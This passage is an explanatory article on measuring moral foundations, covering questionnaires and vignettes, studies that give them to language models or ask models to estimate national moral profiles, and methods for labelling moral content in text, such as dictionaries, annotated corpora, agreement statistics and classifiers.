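The MFQ-2 drops the relevance format. It has 36 statements, six for each of its six foundations, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them or their opinions. Each foundation's score is again the mean of six answers. A score of 3 is above the midpoint of the old scale, which runs from 0 to 5, but at the midpoint of the new one. A program that stores both profiles could convert them to a common range from 0 to 1, where the old 3 becomes 0.6 and the new 3 becomes 0.5. This would align the ends of the scales, but the scores would still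 come from different questions.

### Rating an act instead of a principle

Scott Clifford and colleagues published another instrument, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, in 2015. Each vignette describes in one sentence someone violating a single foundation, and respondents rate the behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gives examples in which a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam (fairness), an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty), and a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders (authority). The set covers liberty as well as the original five foundations. As a control, it also includes breaches of mere convention, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. A respondent who condemns the phone's owner is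 probably reacting to oddness and not to a moral offence.

The vignettes suit the theory better than the questionnaire does. If Haidt is right about intuition, people may not know how relevant purity is to their own thinking, but they can still react to a vignette.

However, a person's reaction to an act depends on more than how much they value the foundation it violates. Maya could value loyalty and still see nothing wrong with a joke about last year's sales. The score also depends on how serious an offence the psychologists described. If someone's ratings average 2.9 for the fairness vignettes and 1.5 for the loyalty ones, they may care more about fairness, or cheating in an exam may be worse than an office joke. Vignettes are therefore useful for comparing respondents who rate the same acts, but the averages don't reliably show how one respondent ranks the foundations.

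People's answers may also change with the level of abstraction. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri, who found that people put more weight on the individualizing foundations when thinking abstractly and more on the binding ones when thinking concretely. This suggests that even an honest, careful respondent could have a different profile when judging principles than when judging acts.

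### Whether a score measures a cause

Psychologists and political scientists often use foundation scores to explain people's politics, on the assumption that moral intuitions come first. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith tested that assumption in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), using two panel studies, which question the same people more than once, and a nationally representative survey.

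A panel can separate the two directions because it measures the same people at different times. Suppose Maya and a few hundred other people answer questions about their morals and politics in 2020 and 2022. A researcher first predicts everyone's 2022 authority score from their 2020 authority score, then checks whether adding their 2020 politics improves the prediction. If it does, their earlier politics helps predict how their authority scores changed. The researcher then does the reverse, predicting 2022 politics from 2020 politics and checking whether adding the 2020 authority score improves the prediction. Hatemi and his colleagues found that ideology predicted later foundation scores, but foundation scores did not predict later ideology.

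Measurement error could produce some of this pattern. People describe their politics fairly steadily, but their scores on a short moral questionnaire are noisier. This noise makes any influence of morals on politics hard to detect. It also makes moral scores poor predictors of the same scores two years later, which leaves more variation for politics to explain. Haidt made a related complaint about Smith's Australian twin study. Repeating the analysis in several samples would not rule out this explanation if the foundation scores were noisy in all of them.

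Defenders of the theory can also point to its distinction between a foundation and a score. A child might be born ready to learn respect for rank and, as an adult, adjust her answers about authority to suit her party. This defence protects the theory, but defenders who use it must accept that an adult's score is partly a product of her politics, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the score as a cause.

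For example, a program might predict from Maya's authority score of 2.0 that she will oppose a new police power. If her scores follow her politics, she may instead take her party's side on it and answer the authority questions differently next year. Her profile would still fairly summarize her views on the day she gave it, and might well predict her other opinions at that time. But the program should not treat the profile as fixed for years, or predict that changing someone's authority score would change their vote.

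### Giving the questions to a language model

To get a profile from a language model, a researcher puts each question and its answer scale into a prompt, tells the model to reply with only a number, and scores the replies as if a person had given them. Most models' output is partly random, so researchers usually ask each question several times and average the results.

Early results made the models look conservative. Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave the MFQ to several older models, such as BERT, and found that they scored higher on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. These models analyse text and cannot hold a conversation, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

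In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) tested four chat models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna. They used the moral statements from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's 2009 paper and compared the models' pooled answers with those of the 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives who had taken that paper's survey. They first gave the models no political identity, then told them to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and finally gave them short biographies, 14 for each side, built from survey data about typical liberals and conservatives. One described a 61-year-old Protestant who owned a hardware store in a small town in Iowa.

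The table shows the models' average minus the human average, in points on a six-point scale. A negative number means the models scored lower.

| Foundation | Neutral prompt, against liberals | Neutral prompt, against conservatives | Liberal prompt, against liberals | Conservative prompt, against conservatives | Conservative biographies, against conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
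| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 | −0.29 | 0.44 | 1.38 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 1.38 |

(The paper prints the 0.49 for purity with a minus sign, but its other comparisons work only if the number is positive.)

With the neutral prompt, the models scored higher than both liberals and conservatives on every foundation. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues concluded that the models had no consistent political lean, and suggested that they may tend to agree with statements. The scores support this suggestion. The neutral answers are 1.6 points from the conservatives' profile and 2.4 from the liberals', measured as the square root of the summed squared differences across foundations. The closeness to conservatives may come from a habit of agreeing rather than from respect for authority or disgust at impurity,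 because a respondent who agrees with everything has a flat profile, and conservatives also tend to have flat profiles.

The models imitated liberals better than they imitated conservatives. With the liberal prompt, their fairness and purity scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of real liberals. With the conservative prompt, their scores differed significantly from those of real conservatives on all five foundations, and from their own neutral scores only on fairness. Models given conservative biographies, such as the hardware store owner's, caricatured conservatives, scoring almost 1.4 points higher than real ones on both authority and purity. These were the largest gaps in the study relative to the spread of answers.

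There are two reasons to be careful with the exact figures. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe a scale from 1 to 6, but the prompt they print uses 0 to 5. If they did not correct for this, every comparison with humans is off by a full point, though the comparisons between prompts would still hold. They also pooled four quite different models, so the average may not describe any one of them.

Models lean the other way on the vignettes. Kirgis gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Kirgis asked each question separately, so earlier answers could not affect later ones. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten replies. For xAI's models and some of OpenAI's, Kirgis could see the probability the model assigned to each answer, so he multiplied each of the three most likely ratings by its probability and added the results. A model that gave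 a 60% chance to a rating of 3, 30% to a 2 and 10% to a 4 would score (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 4) = 2.8. Kirgis then subtracted the average rating Americans gave the same vignette in Clifford and colleagues' survey.

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, and OpenAI's models were especially lenient about it. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies deliberately train their models to value. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year, for example, is telling the truth. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average than the smaller and older ones. The study's newest models date from the first half of 2025, so it cannot show whether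 later models continued the trend.

Subtracting the human rating of each vignette largely corrects for some offences being worse than others. Oliver and colleagues did not include a human comparison. They gave 90 vignettes to GPT-4, DeepSeek V-3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Claude and a Mistral model, five times each, which produced 2,700 ratings. Fairness violations got the highest average, 2.86 out of 4, and loyalty violations the lowest, 1.50. All six models rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of the three binding foundations, by margins ranging from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude. The researchers read this as a bias towards the individualizing foundations. But Kirgis found that models and Americans ranked the foundations in roughly the same order, so an average American might show a similar gap. The differences between models are more informative, since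 all six rated the same acts. DeepSeek V-3 was the strictest overall, with an average of 2.69, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient, with 2.10.

Oliver and colleagues also measured how consistently each model rated the same vignette. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when a model gives each vignette the same rating every time, and close to 0 when repeated ratings of one vignette are no more alike than ratings of different vignettes. GPT-4 scored 0.77 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.51. Scores for single foundations varied much more. Grok 3 scored 0.90 for sanctity, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.05 for loyalty, so its first round of ratings was almost no guide to which disloyal acts it would condemn most in the next round. A model can also score low if it rates nearly every disloyal act a 1 or a 2, because its ratings then differ so little between vignettes. The researchers told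 the models in the prompt that their responses should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, which may have made them more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

After each round, the models described their own religious and political outlook. Of the 30 descriptions of religion, 24 were secular humanist, and of the 30 descriptions of politics, 21 were progressive. These self-descriptions fit the vignette results better than they fit the answers Smith-Vaniz and colleagues collected.

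The contrast between principles and acts also appears within single models. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave both the MFQ and the vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model was reasonably consistent within each instrument, but the values it endorsed in the questionnaire did not match the acts it condemned in the vignettes. A designer who wants a model's moral profile therefore has at least two to choose from, and neither is an obvious default.

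### Whether a model's answers predict what it does

One way to choose is to check which answers match the model's behaviour. Jung and colleagues did this for the MFQ, a sexism questionnaire and a racism questionnaire, using 17 models from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They first changed the questions in ways that should not matter, and counted how many answers stayed exactly the same. When they reworded the MFQ questions without changing the meaning, models kept between 41% and 85% of their answers. People are inconsistent too, and most models were within the range of 144 Americans who answered both versions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, models kept between 40% and 72% of their answers. Earlier research found that this change has little or no effect on people. Even replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark changed about a third of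 Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, though some of those changes may have been random.

Each foundation score is the average of six answers, so changing one answer from 4 to 3 lowers the score by only 0.17 and does not necessarily spoil the profile. The reversed scale is more worrying, because if a model tends to pick options near the top of a list, its errors will all go in the same direction and will not average out.

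Some of the models' scores correlated in ways that researchers expect from people. Models that scored higher on authority tended to agree more with patronising statements about women (correlation 0.43), and those that scored higher on fairness tended to agree somewhat less with hostile statements about women (correlation −0.37). Someone who looked only at questionnaires could reasonably conclude that the MFQ works on language models.

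Jung and colleagues then asked the models for advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, each of which they had linked to one foundation. In one authority dilemma, Julia wonders whether to tell her colleagues that her boss deliberately left them out of an event. Advice to keep quiet counts in favour of authority. GPT-4o, which was not one of the tested models, judged which action each piece of advice supported, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time in a sample of 100. If the MFQ measures something that guides a model's behaviour, models with high authority scores should side with the boss more often.

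For all five foundations, the correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and their advice was negative or weakly positive. The mismatch was worse for the other two questionnaires, where some of the models with the lowest sexism or racism scores showed the most bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about a sensitive subject can trigger a model's safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter does not. They recommend testing models on tasks similar to those people use them for.

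The advice test also has limits. The models gave very similar advice. The share that favoured authority ranged only from 23% to 34%, and a single model's figure could shift by several percentage points between runs. Such small differences make a strong correlation hard to find among 16 models (one could not follow the instructions). Some of the dilemmas also fit their foundations badly. In a care dilemma, a gentle pet dog has bitten and seriously injured a child, and the owner must decide whether to have it put down. The scoring counts sparing the dog as going against care, although the MFQ measures care partly by whether people condemn hurting a defenceless animal. The same concern for animals could therefore raise a model's care score on the questionnaire and lower it on the advice test.

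So the study does not prove that language models lack stable moral tendencies. But a high MFQ score for care does not show that a model will give caring advice. A company that wants to know how its model advises people would do better to score a large sample of that advice. The vignettes are closer to this than the MFQ is, but they still require the model to rate a stranger's behaviour from 0 to 4, which few users ask a chatbot to do.

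Models may also match human answers more closely when the questions were in their training text. Both the MFQ and the vignettes have been public for years, so that text may include them along with typical human answers. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then resembled human ratings significantly less, though the size of the drop varied between models. Researchers who want to substitute a model for human respondents should therefore check it against real people on their own questions, and not rely on a good match with published ones.

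### Guessing other people's answers

Researchers have no direct measure of a model's values, so they can't easily check whether its answers reflect them. But they can check a model's estimates of how other people would answer by asking those people. Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari did this in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. The study took its six foundations from the MFQ-2, which Graham and Atari had also worked on.

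*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer each question, and repeated every query ten times. With 36 questions, 48 countries and ten repeats, each version gave 17,280 answers, so the total of 103,680 corresponds to six versions. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

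They measured the overall error for a country as the distance between its real and estimated profiles, using the same square-root method as above but with six foundations. Suppose people in a country average 4.2 for purity and 3.8 for equality, and a model's estimates are 3.4 and 3.2 but correct for the other four. The errors are 0.8 and 0.6, and the distance is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1.0. Estimates that were too high by the same amounts would give the same distance, so the researchers also looked at the direction of the errors.

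The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority for Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity for most countries. The gaps between the models' estimates and people's scores were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. According to UMass Amherst (2026), where Zewail and Atari work, GPT-4o was also more accurate about Western nations.

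The models still underestimated the moral concern of non-Western populations when questioned in languages other than English. The researchers ran this test because the most obvious explanation for the underestimates was that the models had learned mainly from English text and were answering English questions. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and then questioned the models in the same languages. The same pattern appeared with Curry's seven types of cooperation and a data set covering 63 countries, so it does not depend on Haidt's categories. Atari suspects that the pattern comes from both the training data and the later stage of training in which human reviewers, many of them Western, teach a model which answers are acceptable.

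Models clearly predict people's answers badly, but it is less certain that they underestimate people's values. If people in some countries agree more readily with survey statements, a model that did not account for this would underestimate their answers even if it understood their morals perfectly. The problem is greatest for purity, whose average scores cannot be compared between countries even on the MFQ-2.

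Either way, a program should not use a language model to guess a missing profile from someone's nationality. A Nigerian user's purity score would probably be too low even for the average Nigerian respondent, and the program would treat it as if the user had supplied it. The true error could be larger than the study suggests, because its main survey was online and, as Dolan notes, the participants may have been better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their compatriots. If such people are also closer to Western views, the models' guesses would be even less accurate for the people the survey did not reach.

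## Foundations as labels on text

A questionnaire produces a profile only for someone who answers it. People express far more of their moral opinions in sermons, news articles and online posts, so researchers also build software that labels text with the foundations it expresses. Some labelling schemes also record the virtue or vice side, so that praise for a nurse gets "care" and a report of a beating gets "harm". The label describes the text and not its writer, who may be quoting someone else or attacking the value in question. A program therefore can't treat a count of the labels on someone's texts as their foundation profile.

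### Word lists

Graham, Haidt and Nosek made the first Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) for their 2009 paper. They took words from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues and assigned each to a foundation. A program counted how often the words for each foundation appeared in a text. They tried the dictionary on sermons from Unitarian churches, which are mostly liberal, and Baptist churches, which are mostly conservative. The Unitarian sermons contained more care and fairness words, and the Baptist sermons contained more authority and purity words.

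This result has not held up well. In 2020 the psychologist Jeremy Frimer published a much larger replication, covering politics and the media as well as religion. His tests reproduced the original differences only 30% of the time, and the effects were far smaller. Liberals and conservatives may differ less in their vocabulary than in their survey answers, or counting words may be a poor way to detect the difference.

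Frimer had also led work on MFD 2.0, a second version of the dictionary, with Haidt, Graham and others. They used a word embedding to extend lists of words chosen by experts. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. MFD 2.0 has over 2,000 words, up from nearly 600 in the first dictionary. With either dictionary, a 200-word text containing four care words gets a care score of 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02.

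### Letting a crowd weight the words

Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, objected to how the words in the lists were chosen and scored. The theory describes moral judgement as fast and intuitive, but a few experts had chosen the words slowly and deliberately. The lists also assigned most words to only one foundation each and gave every word equal weight, so a word for wounding counted as much as a word for killing.

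They recruited 854 Americans online, of whom 557 finished the task. Each annotator received news articles from outlets ranging from the Huffington Post to Breitbart, with one randomly assigned foundation per article, and highlighted every passage that seemed to express that foundation. After cleaning, Hopp and colleagues had 36,011 highlights from 991 articles. They then calculated a probability for each word and foundation:

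probability = times annotators highlighted the word for the foundation ÷ times annotators assigned that foundation saw the word

In an example from Hopp and colleagues, annotators looking for care see the word "kill" 500 times and include it in a highlight 400 times, so its care probability is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. A word's five probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because different people looked for each foundation. The researchers kept the 3,270 words that annotators had highlighted at least five times for some foundation and seen at least ten times.

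The annotators highlighted passages of at least three words, so an ordinary word that often appears near violent ones also gets a high care probability. The original MFD also influenced the new dictionary, because Hopp and colleagues had discarded articles that contained none of the MFD's words.

They gave each word a second set of five numbers, from −1 to +1, to represent virtue and vice. These are averages of the emotional tone of the highlighted passages in which the word appeared, as measured by VADER, a program that rates text as positive or negative. Tone is only a rough guide to virtue. For example, a report of a firefighter who died saving a child is sad but describes an admirable act.

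To score a document, the software removes very common words such as "the", looks up the rest, and averages the probabilities of the words it finds. For a document with M matching words, the care score is:

care score = (care probability of word 1 + … + care probability of word M) ÷ M

It calculates the other four foundations and the five tone scores in the same way. Take the sentence "The police protect children", with probabilities invented for illustration:

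| Word | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| protect | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| children | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Sentence score** | **0.35** | **0.15** | **0.15** | **0.20** | **0.10** |

The sentence scores highest on care and second highest on authority, which seems reasonable. But the software divides by the number of matching words, not the length of the text, so a thousand-word article about gardening whose only match was "protect" would score 0.50 for care, higher than this sentence.

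Hopp and colleagues tested the three dictionaries on 1,607 news articles shared on Facebook. The eMFD scores explained more of the variation in how often people shared an article than the other two did, but still only 2.9%, against 0.8% for the MFD and 0.7% for MFD 2.0. Scores from different dictionaries were also only loosely correlated. Across articles, eMFD care scores correlated at 0.62 with MFD 2.0 counts of harm words, but eMFD loyalty scores correlated at only 0.16 with its counts of betrayal words. Researchers have since used the same crowd method to build a dictionary for the theory of morality as cooperation. In *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, Malik, Youk and colleagues report that it outperformed the earlier dictionaries in most of ten tests.

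### The fields in a news database

GDELT, a database that monitors news coverage around the world, publishes eMFD values for the articles it processes. The GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added To GCAM!* lists eleven fields:

| Field | Name | Content |
|---|---|---|
| c42.1 | moralwordcount | Number of words in the article that are in the eMFD |
| v.42.2 | care_p | Care probability |
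| v.42.3 | fairness_p | Fairness probability |
| v.42.4 | loyalty_p | Loyalty probability |
| v.42.5 | authority_p | Authority probability |
| v.42.6 | sanctity_p | Sanctity probability |
| v.42.7 | care_sent | Care tone |
| v.42.8 | fairness_sent | Fairness tone |
| v.42.9 | loyalty_sent | Loyalty tone |
| v.42.10 | authority_sent | Authority tone |
| v.42.11 | sanctity_sent | Sanctity tone |

The first field helps with the gardening problem. GDELT also publishes each article's total word count, wc, so a program can divide the number of matches by wc to get the density of moral words, and could ignore articles below some threshold. An 800-word article with 120 matches has a density of 0.15. The ten other fields are intermediate values, and the GDELT Project refers users to the eMFD scoring guide for the final calculation.

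With this format, a program can compare the moral vocabulary of millions of articles without storing their text. But GDELT's eleven fields do not record who did what to whom. An article about police protecting protesters and one about protesters attacking police could have very similar values. The software that Hopp and colleagues released with the dictionary includes a second method that partly addresses this. It analyses the grammar of each sentence and links moral words to the people or countries involved. In a sentence about the United States condemning North Korea, it records the United States as the one condemning and North Korea as the target.

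### Where word matching fails

The simplest failure involves negation. "The police do not protect children" gets the same scores as the sentence in the worked example, because such software usually removes common words, including "do" and "not". "Children protect the police" also gets the same scores, because the calculation does not use word order.

Irony causes a similar error. If a parent leaves two children alone in a hot car and a neighbour writes "Great job protecting those kids", the word "protecting" raises the care score and the cheerful tone suggests virtue. A program that records only the foundation would correctly label the comment as care, but one that also records virtue or vice would label it as virtue when the neighbour is criticising a vice.

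Many words have several meanings. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that "bully" can be a noun, a verb or an old-fashioned adjective meaning "excellent". They also found a 140-word post that counted as an authority text only because it contained "refuse" once, although people can refuse things that have nothing to do with authority. MFD 2.0 also omits some forms of the words it lists. It includes "deify", for example, but not "deified".

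Some entries reflect social stereotypes. MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care. When Nguyen and colleagues scored posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, posts mentioning mothers scored higher on care and posts mentioning fathers scored higher on authority. A researcher could mistake this difference for a finding about families when it came from the word list.

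The three dictionaries also have few words in common. The MFD and MFD 2.0 share only 281 words, less than half of the smaller list, and 89.5% of the eMFD's words appear in neither of the other two. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same posts and reach different conclusions just because they chose different dictionaries.

These problems are worse in short texts, which contain few matches. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six language models whether someone who witnesses a crime should report it, varying the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness was to the culprit. It also asked whether people do report such crimes, and whether the model itself would. It then scored the models' written reasons with MFD 2.0. The reasons averaged about five moral words each, and sanctity words were so rare that the researchers dropped that foundation from their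 analysis.

Dropping sanctity made sense for this experiment because it used only assault, fraud and burglary. But someone who stored the results as profiles would have to record sanctity as missing, not as zero. A zero would suggest that the models placed no weight on sanctity, when the scenarios gave them little reason to mention it.

With five words, each one also has a large effect on the scores. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary. Its reasons scored 0.6 for fairness, 0.2 for care, 0.2 for authority and 0 for loyalty, which corresponds to three fairness words and one each for care and authority. Loyalty scored 0 because the model used no word from the loyalty list, even though its reasons included a direct point about loyalty, that personal relationships should not outweigh the duty to act.

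The researchers compared the models' predictions of human behaviour with the judgements of four human annotators on 80 scenarios. The loyalty shares correlated at about 0.7 with the foundations the annotators chose, but the care shares did so at about −0.54. The models could have weighed care differently from the annotators, or they could have used words like "harm" only to describe the crime, since the dictionary counts such words in both cases.

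### Texts that people have labelled

To avoid these problems, researchers train classifiers, programs that learn to label texts from large collections that people have already labelled. In 2020, Joe Hoover, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues published one such collection, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Twenty-three trained annotators labelled the tweets with ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each foundation, or marked them as non-moral. Most tweets have three or four annotators, and a few have as many as eight.

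*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) added 16,123 comments from 12 Reddit forums on American politics, French politics and everyday life. It replaced fairness with equality and proportionality, and used the label "thin morality" for comments that make a moral judgement without clearly referring to any foundation. Annotators also recorded how confident they were and whether the moral content was explicit.

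By majority vote, annotators labeled 2,414 Reddit comments as thin morality, more than they labeled with any single foundation. Care came next with 2,032, while loyalty had 598 and purity (the corpus's name for sanctity) had 323. A program with fields only for the foundations could not record the judgment in a comment such as "That was just wrong." Moral language is rarer on Reddit than these counts suggest. Trager and colleagues oversampled comments whose words resembled a list of moral terms, because a random sample would have contained too few moral comments to train a classifier.

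The annotators were not typical readers either. Trager and colleagues trained 27 American undergraduates for two months and chose five to do most of the work, partly because they agreed well with the others. The annotators leaned liberal and came from families wealthier than the American average. The researchers share the annotators' MFQ-2 answers on request, so someone could test whether people who value purity also notice it more often in text.

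*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,671 Chinese posts from the social network Weibo on topics such as animal protection, real estate and the Hangzhou Asian Games. Three trained students labelled each post. Cao and colleagues suggest that people on Weibo often express moral feeling indirectly, because they want to preserve face and because the site's strict moderation discourages open anger. An English dictionary translated word for word would therefore probably miss much of it.

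A label also means something slightly different in each collection. A tweet in the Twitter corpus can have several labels, but Cao and colleagues kept only the most significant one for each Weibo post. A post that praises volunteers for both kindness and patriotism could have two labels on Twitter but only one on Weibo. Someone who combined the collections might wrongly conclude that Chinese writers mix foundations less often.

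### How far annotators agree

If trained people disagree about a label, a classifier has no clear answer to learn. One common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators check 100 comments for purity. Each marks three comments, and they have only one in common. They therefore disagree about four comments, or 4%. If their six marks had been placed at random, they would have disagreed about 5.8% of the comments. Alpha is 1 − 4 ÷ 5.8, or about 0.3, even though the annotators gave the same answer for 96 of the 100 comments.

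In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) calculated alpha for each foundation in the Twitter corpus. Agreement was low to moderate throughout, and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

Another measure, PABAK, ignores how common a label is. With two possible answers, it is twice the proportion of matching answers, minus 1. The two annotators in the example would score 2 × 0.96 − 1 = 0.92, which sounds excellent. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, calculated PABAK for three collections, including the news passages that Hopp and colleagues had used for the eMFD:

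| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| News | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On Twitter, annotators agree most on care and least on authority, broadly as Ren and colleagues found. On Reddit the order nearly reverses, and agreement is highest for sanctity, probably because sanctity is so rare there. By majority vote it appears in only 2% of comments, so annotators can agree almost all the time by not applying the label. A high PABAK for a rare foundation is therefore weak evidence that two people would pick out the same texts.

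Agreement between annotators varies with the topic as well as the foundation. Cao and colleagues reported a Fleiss's kappa, which also corrects for chance, of 0.92 for posts about animal protection but only 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods. Their annotators discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Trager and colleagues warn that pushing annotators to agree can hide real differences in how people read moral language, so they told theirs to aim for consistency without ignoring their own beliefs.

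### What a majority vote discards

Most researchers combine the annotators' answers into one label before training a classifier. Under a majority vote, a tweet counts as expressing purity only if at least half of its annotators said so. If one annotator out of four sees purity in a tweet, the stored label is the same as if nobody had.

Other researchers count a label if even one annotator chose it, which keeps minority readings but exaggerates them. In the Twitter corpus, 9% of individual judgements were for purity, but when Nguyen and colleagues applied this rule, 22% of tweets received that label. For care, the figures were 20% and 41%. The proportion of tweets labelled as moral therefore depends heavily on how researchers combine annotators' judgements.

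A value model could avoid choosing between the rules by storing the votes. "Purity: 1 of 4" takes little more space than "purity: no", and a program can apply either rule to it later. Storing each annotator's identity as well would show whether the same people keep seeing purity where others do not.

Ren and colleagues used those identities to predict how each annotator would label a text. They started with BERT, which converts a text into a list of numbers, and trained it to classify each text as virtue, vice or absent for each foundation. They then added a layer with separate settings for each annotator.

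In the simpler version, each annotator has three numbers, which the program adds to the scores for the three options. Suppose BERT gives a tweet 1.0 for care, 0.5 for harm and 1.2 for neither. For an annotator whose numbers are +0.4, 0 and −0.4, the totals are 1.4, 0.5 and 0.8, so the program predicts "care". For an annotator whose numbers are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, the totals are 0.7, 0.5 and 1.5, so it predicts "neither". The fuller version gives each annotator hundreds of settings, so the program can also learn which kinds of text that person reads differently.

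Ren and colleagues measured success with F1, which combines precision, the proportion of the program's labels that are correct, and recall, the proportion of the correct labels that the program finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a program must do well on both to score highly. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average F1 for predicting individual answers rose from 62.6 with ordinary BERT to 66.8 with the simpler layer and 72.8 with the fuller one. Purity improved most, from 56.3 to 72.9, and authority rose from 57.3 to 71.3. Fairness improved least, from 69.7 to 74.9.

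Much of the disagreement among annotators follows a pattern. Some rarely saw moral content, while others preferred vice labels to virtue labels. The patterns also varied by foundation. Two annotators who both tended to see harm differed on fairness, where one usually chose "absent" and the other favoured the virtue label.

It is less clear that these patterns are moral perspectives. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with a record of how often each annotator had used each label, the program did about equally well. Someone who rarely marks purity may care little about it, or may want stronger evidence before using the label. Ren and colleagues could not check which was true because they had no information about the annotators' politics or values. Some annotators also never labelled the same tweets as others, so the fuller version may have used who labelled a tweet as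 a clue to its topic.

The fuller version was also much worse at predicting the combined label, partly because it had to predict how annotators would label topics they had never seen. It can imitate only the 23 annotators it was trained on. Trager and colleagues got only modest gains from modelling individual annotators on Reddit data. They had far fewer annotators, chosen partly for their agreement, so there was probably less variation to learn.

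### Classifiers and unfamiliar topics

A classifier learns from whole sentences, so it can in principle tell "protect" from "do not protect". Nguyen and colleagues first released their classifier, Mformer, in 2023. They built it by training RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and sentences from news articles. Mformer consists of five classifiers, one per foundation, and each scores a text from 0 to 1. It does not distinguish virtue from vice, partly because cultures disagree about which is which.

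Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation on unseen texts from the same three sources. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A simpler method, which compared the average embedding of a text with that of a few typical words for each foundation, had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.59. Mformer did best on tweets, with 0.91 for authority, and worst on news sentences, with 0.71 to 0.75.

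They also tested Mformer on four collections it had not been trained on. On the Moral Foundations Vignettes, it scored 0.95 for authority but only 0.75 for loyalty, partly because it confused the two. For example, it labeled a head cheerleader booing her own school's team as a case of authority rather than loyalty. It scored between 0.65 and 0.80 on two large collections of everyday moral rules, although some of the human labels there look wrong. For example, annotators had not marked care for a rule about tempering honesty with compassion.

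Better labels can change research findings. An earlier study of the Reddit forum used MFD 2.0 and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent in posts about family and marriage. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty was prominent. They also analyzed a set of tweets and found links between three foundations and views of Donald Trump, where researchers using the original MFD had found none.

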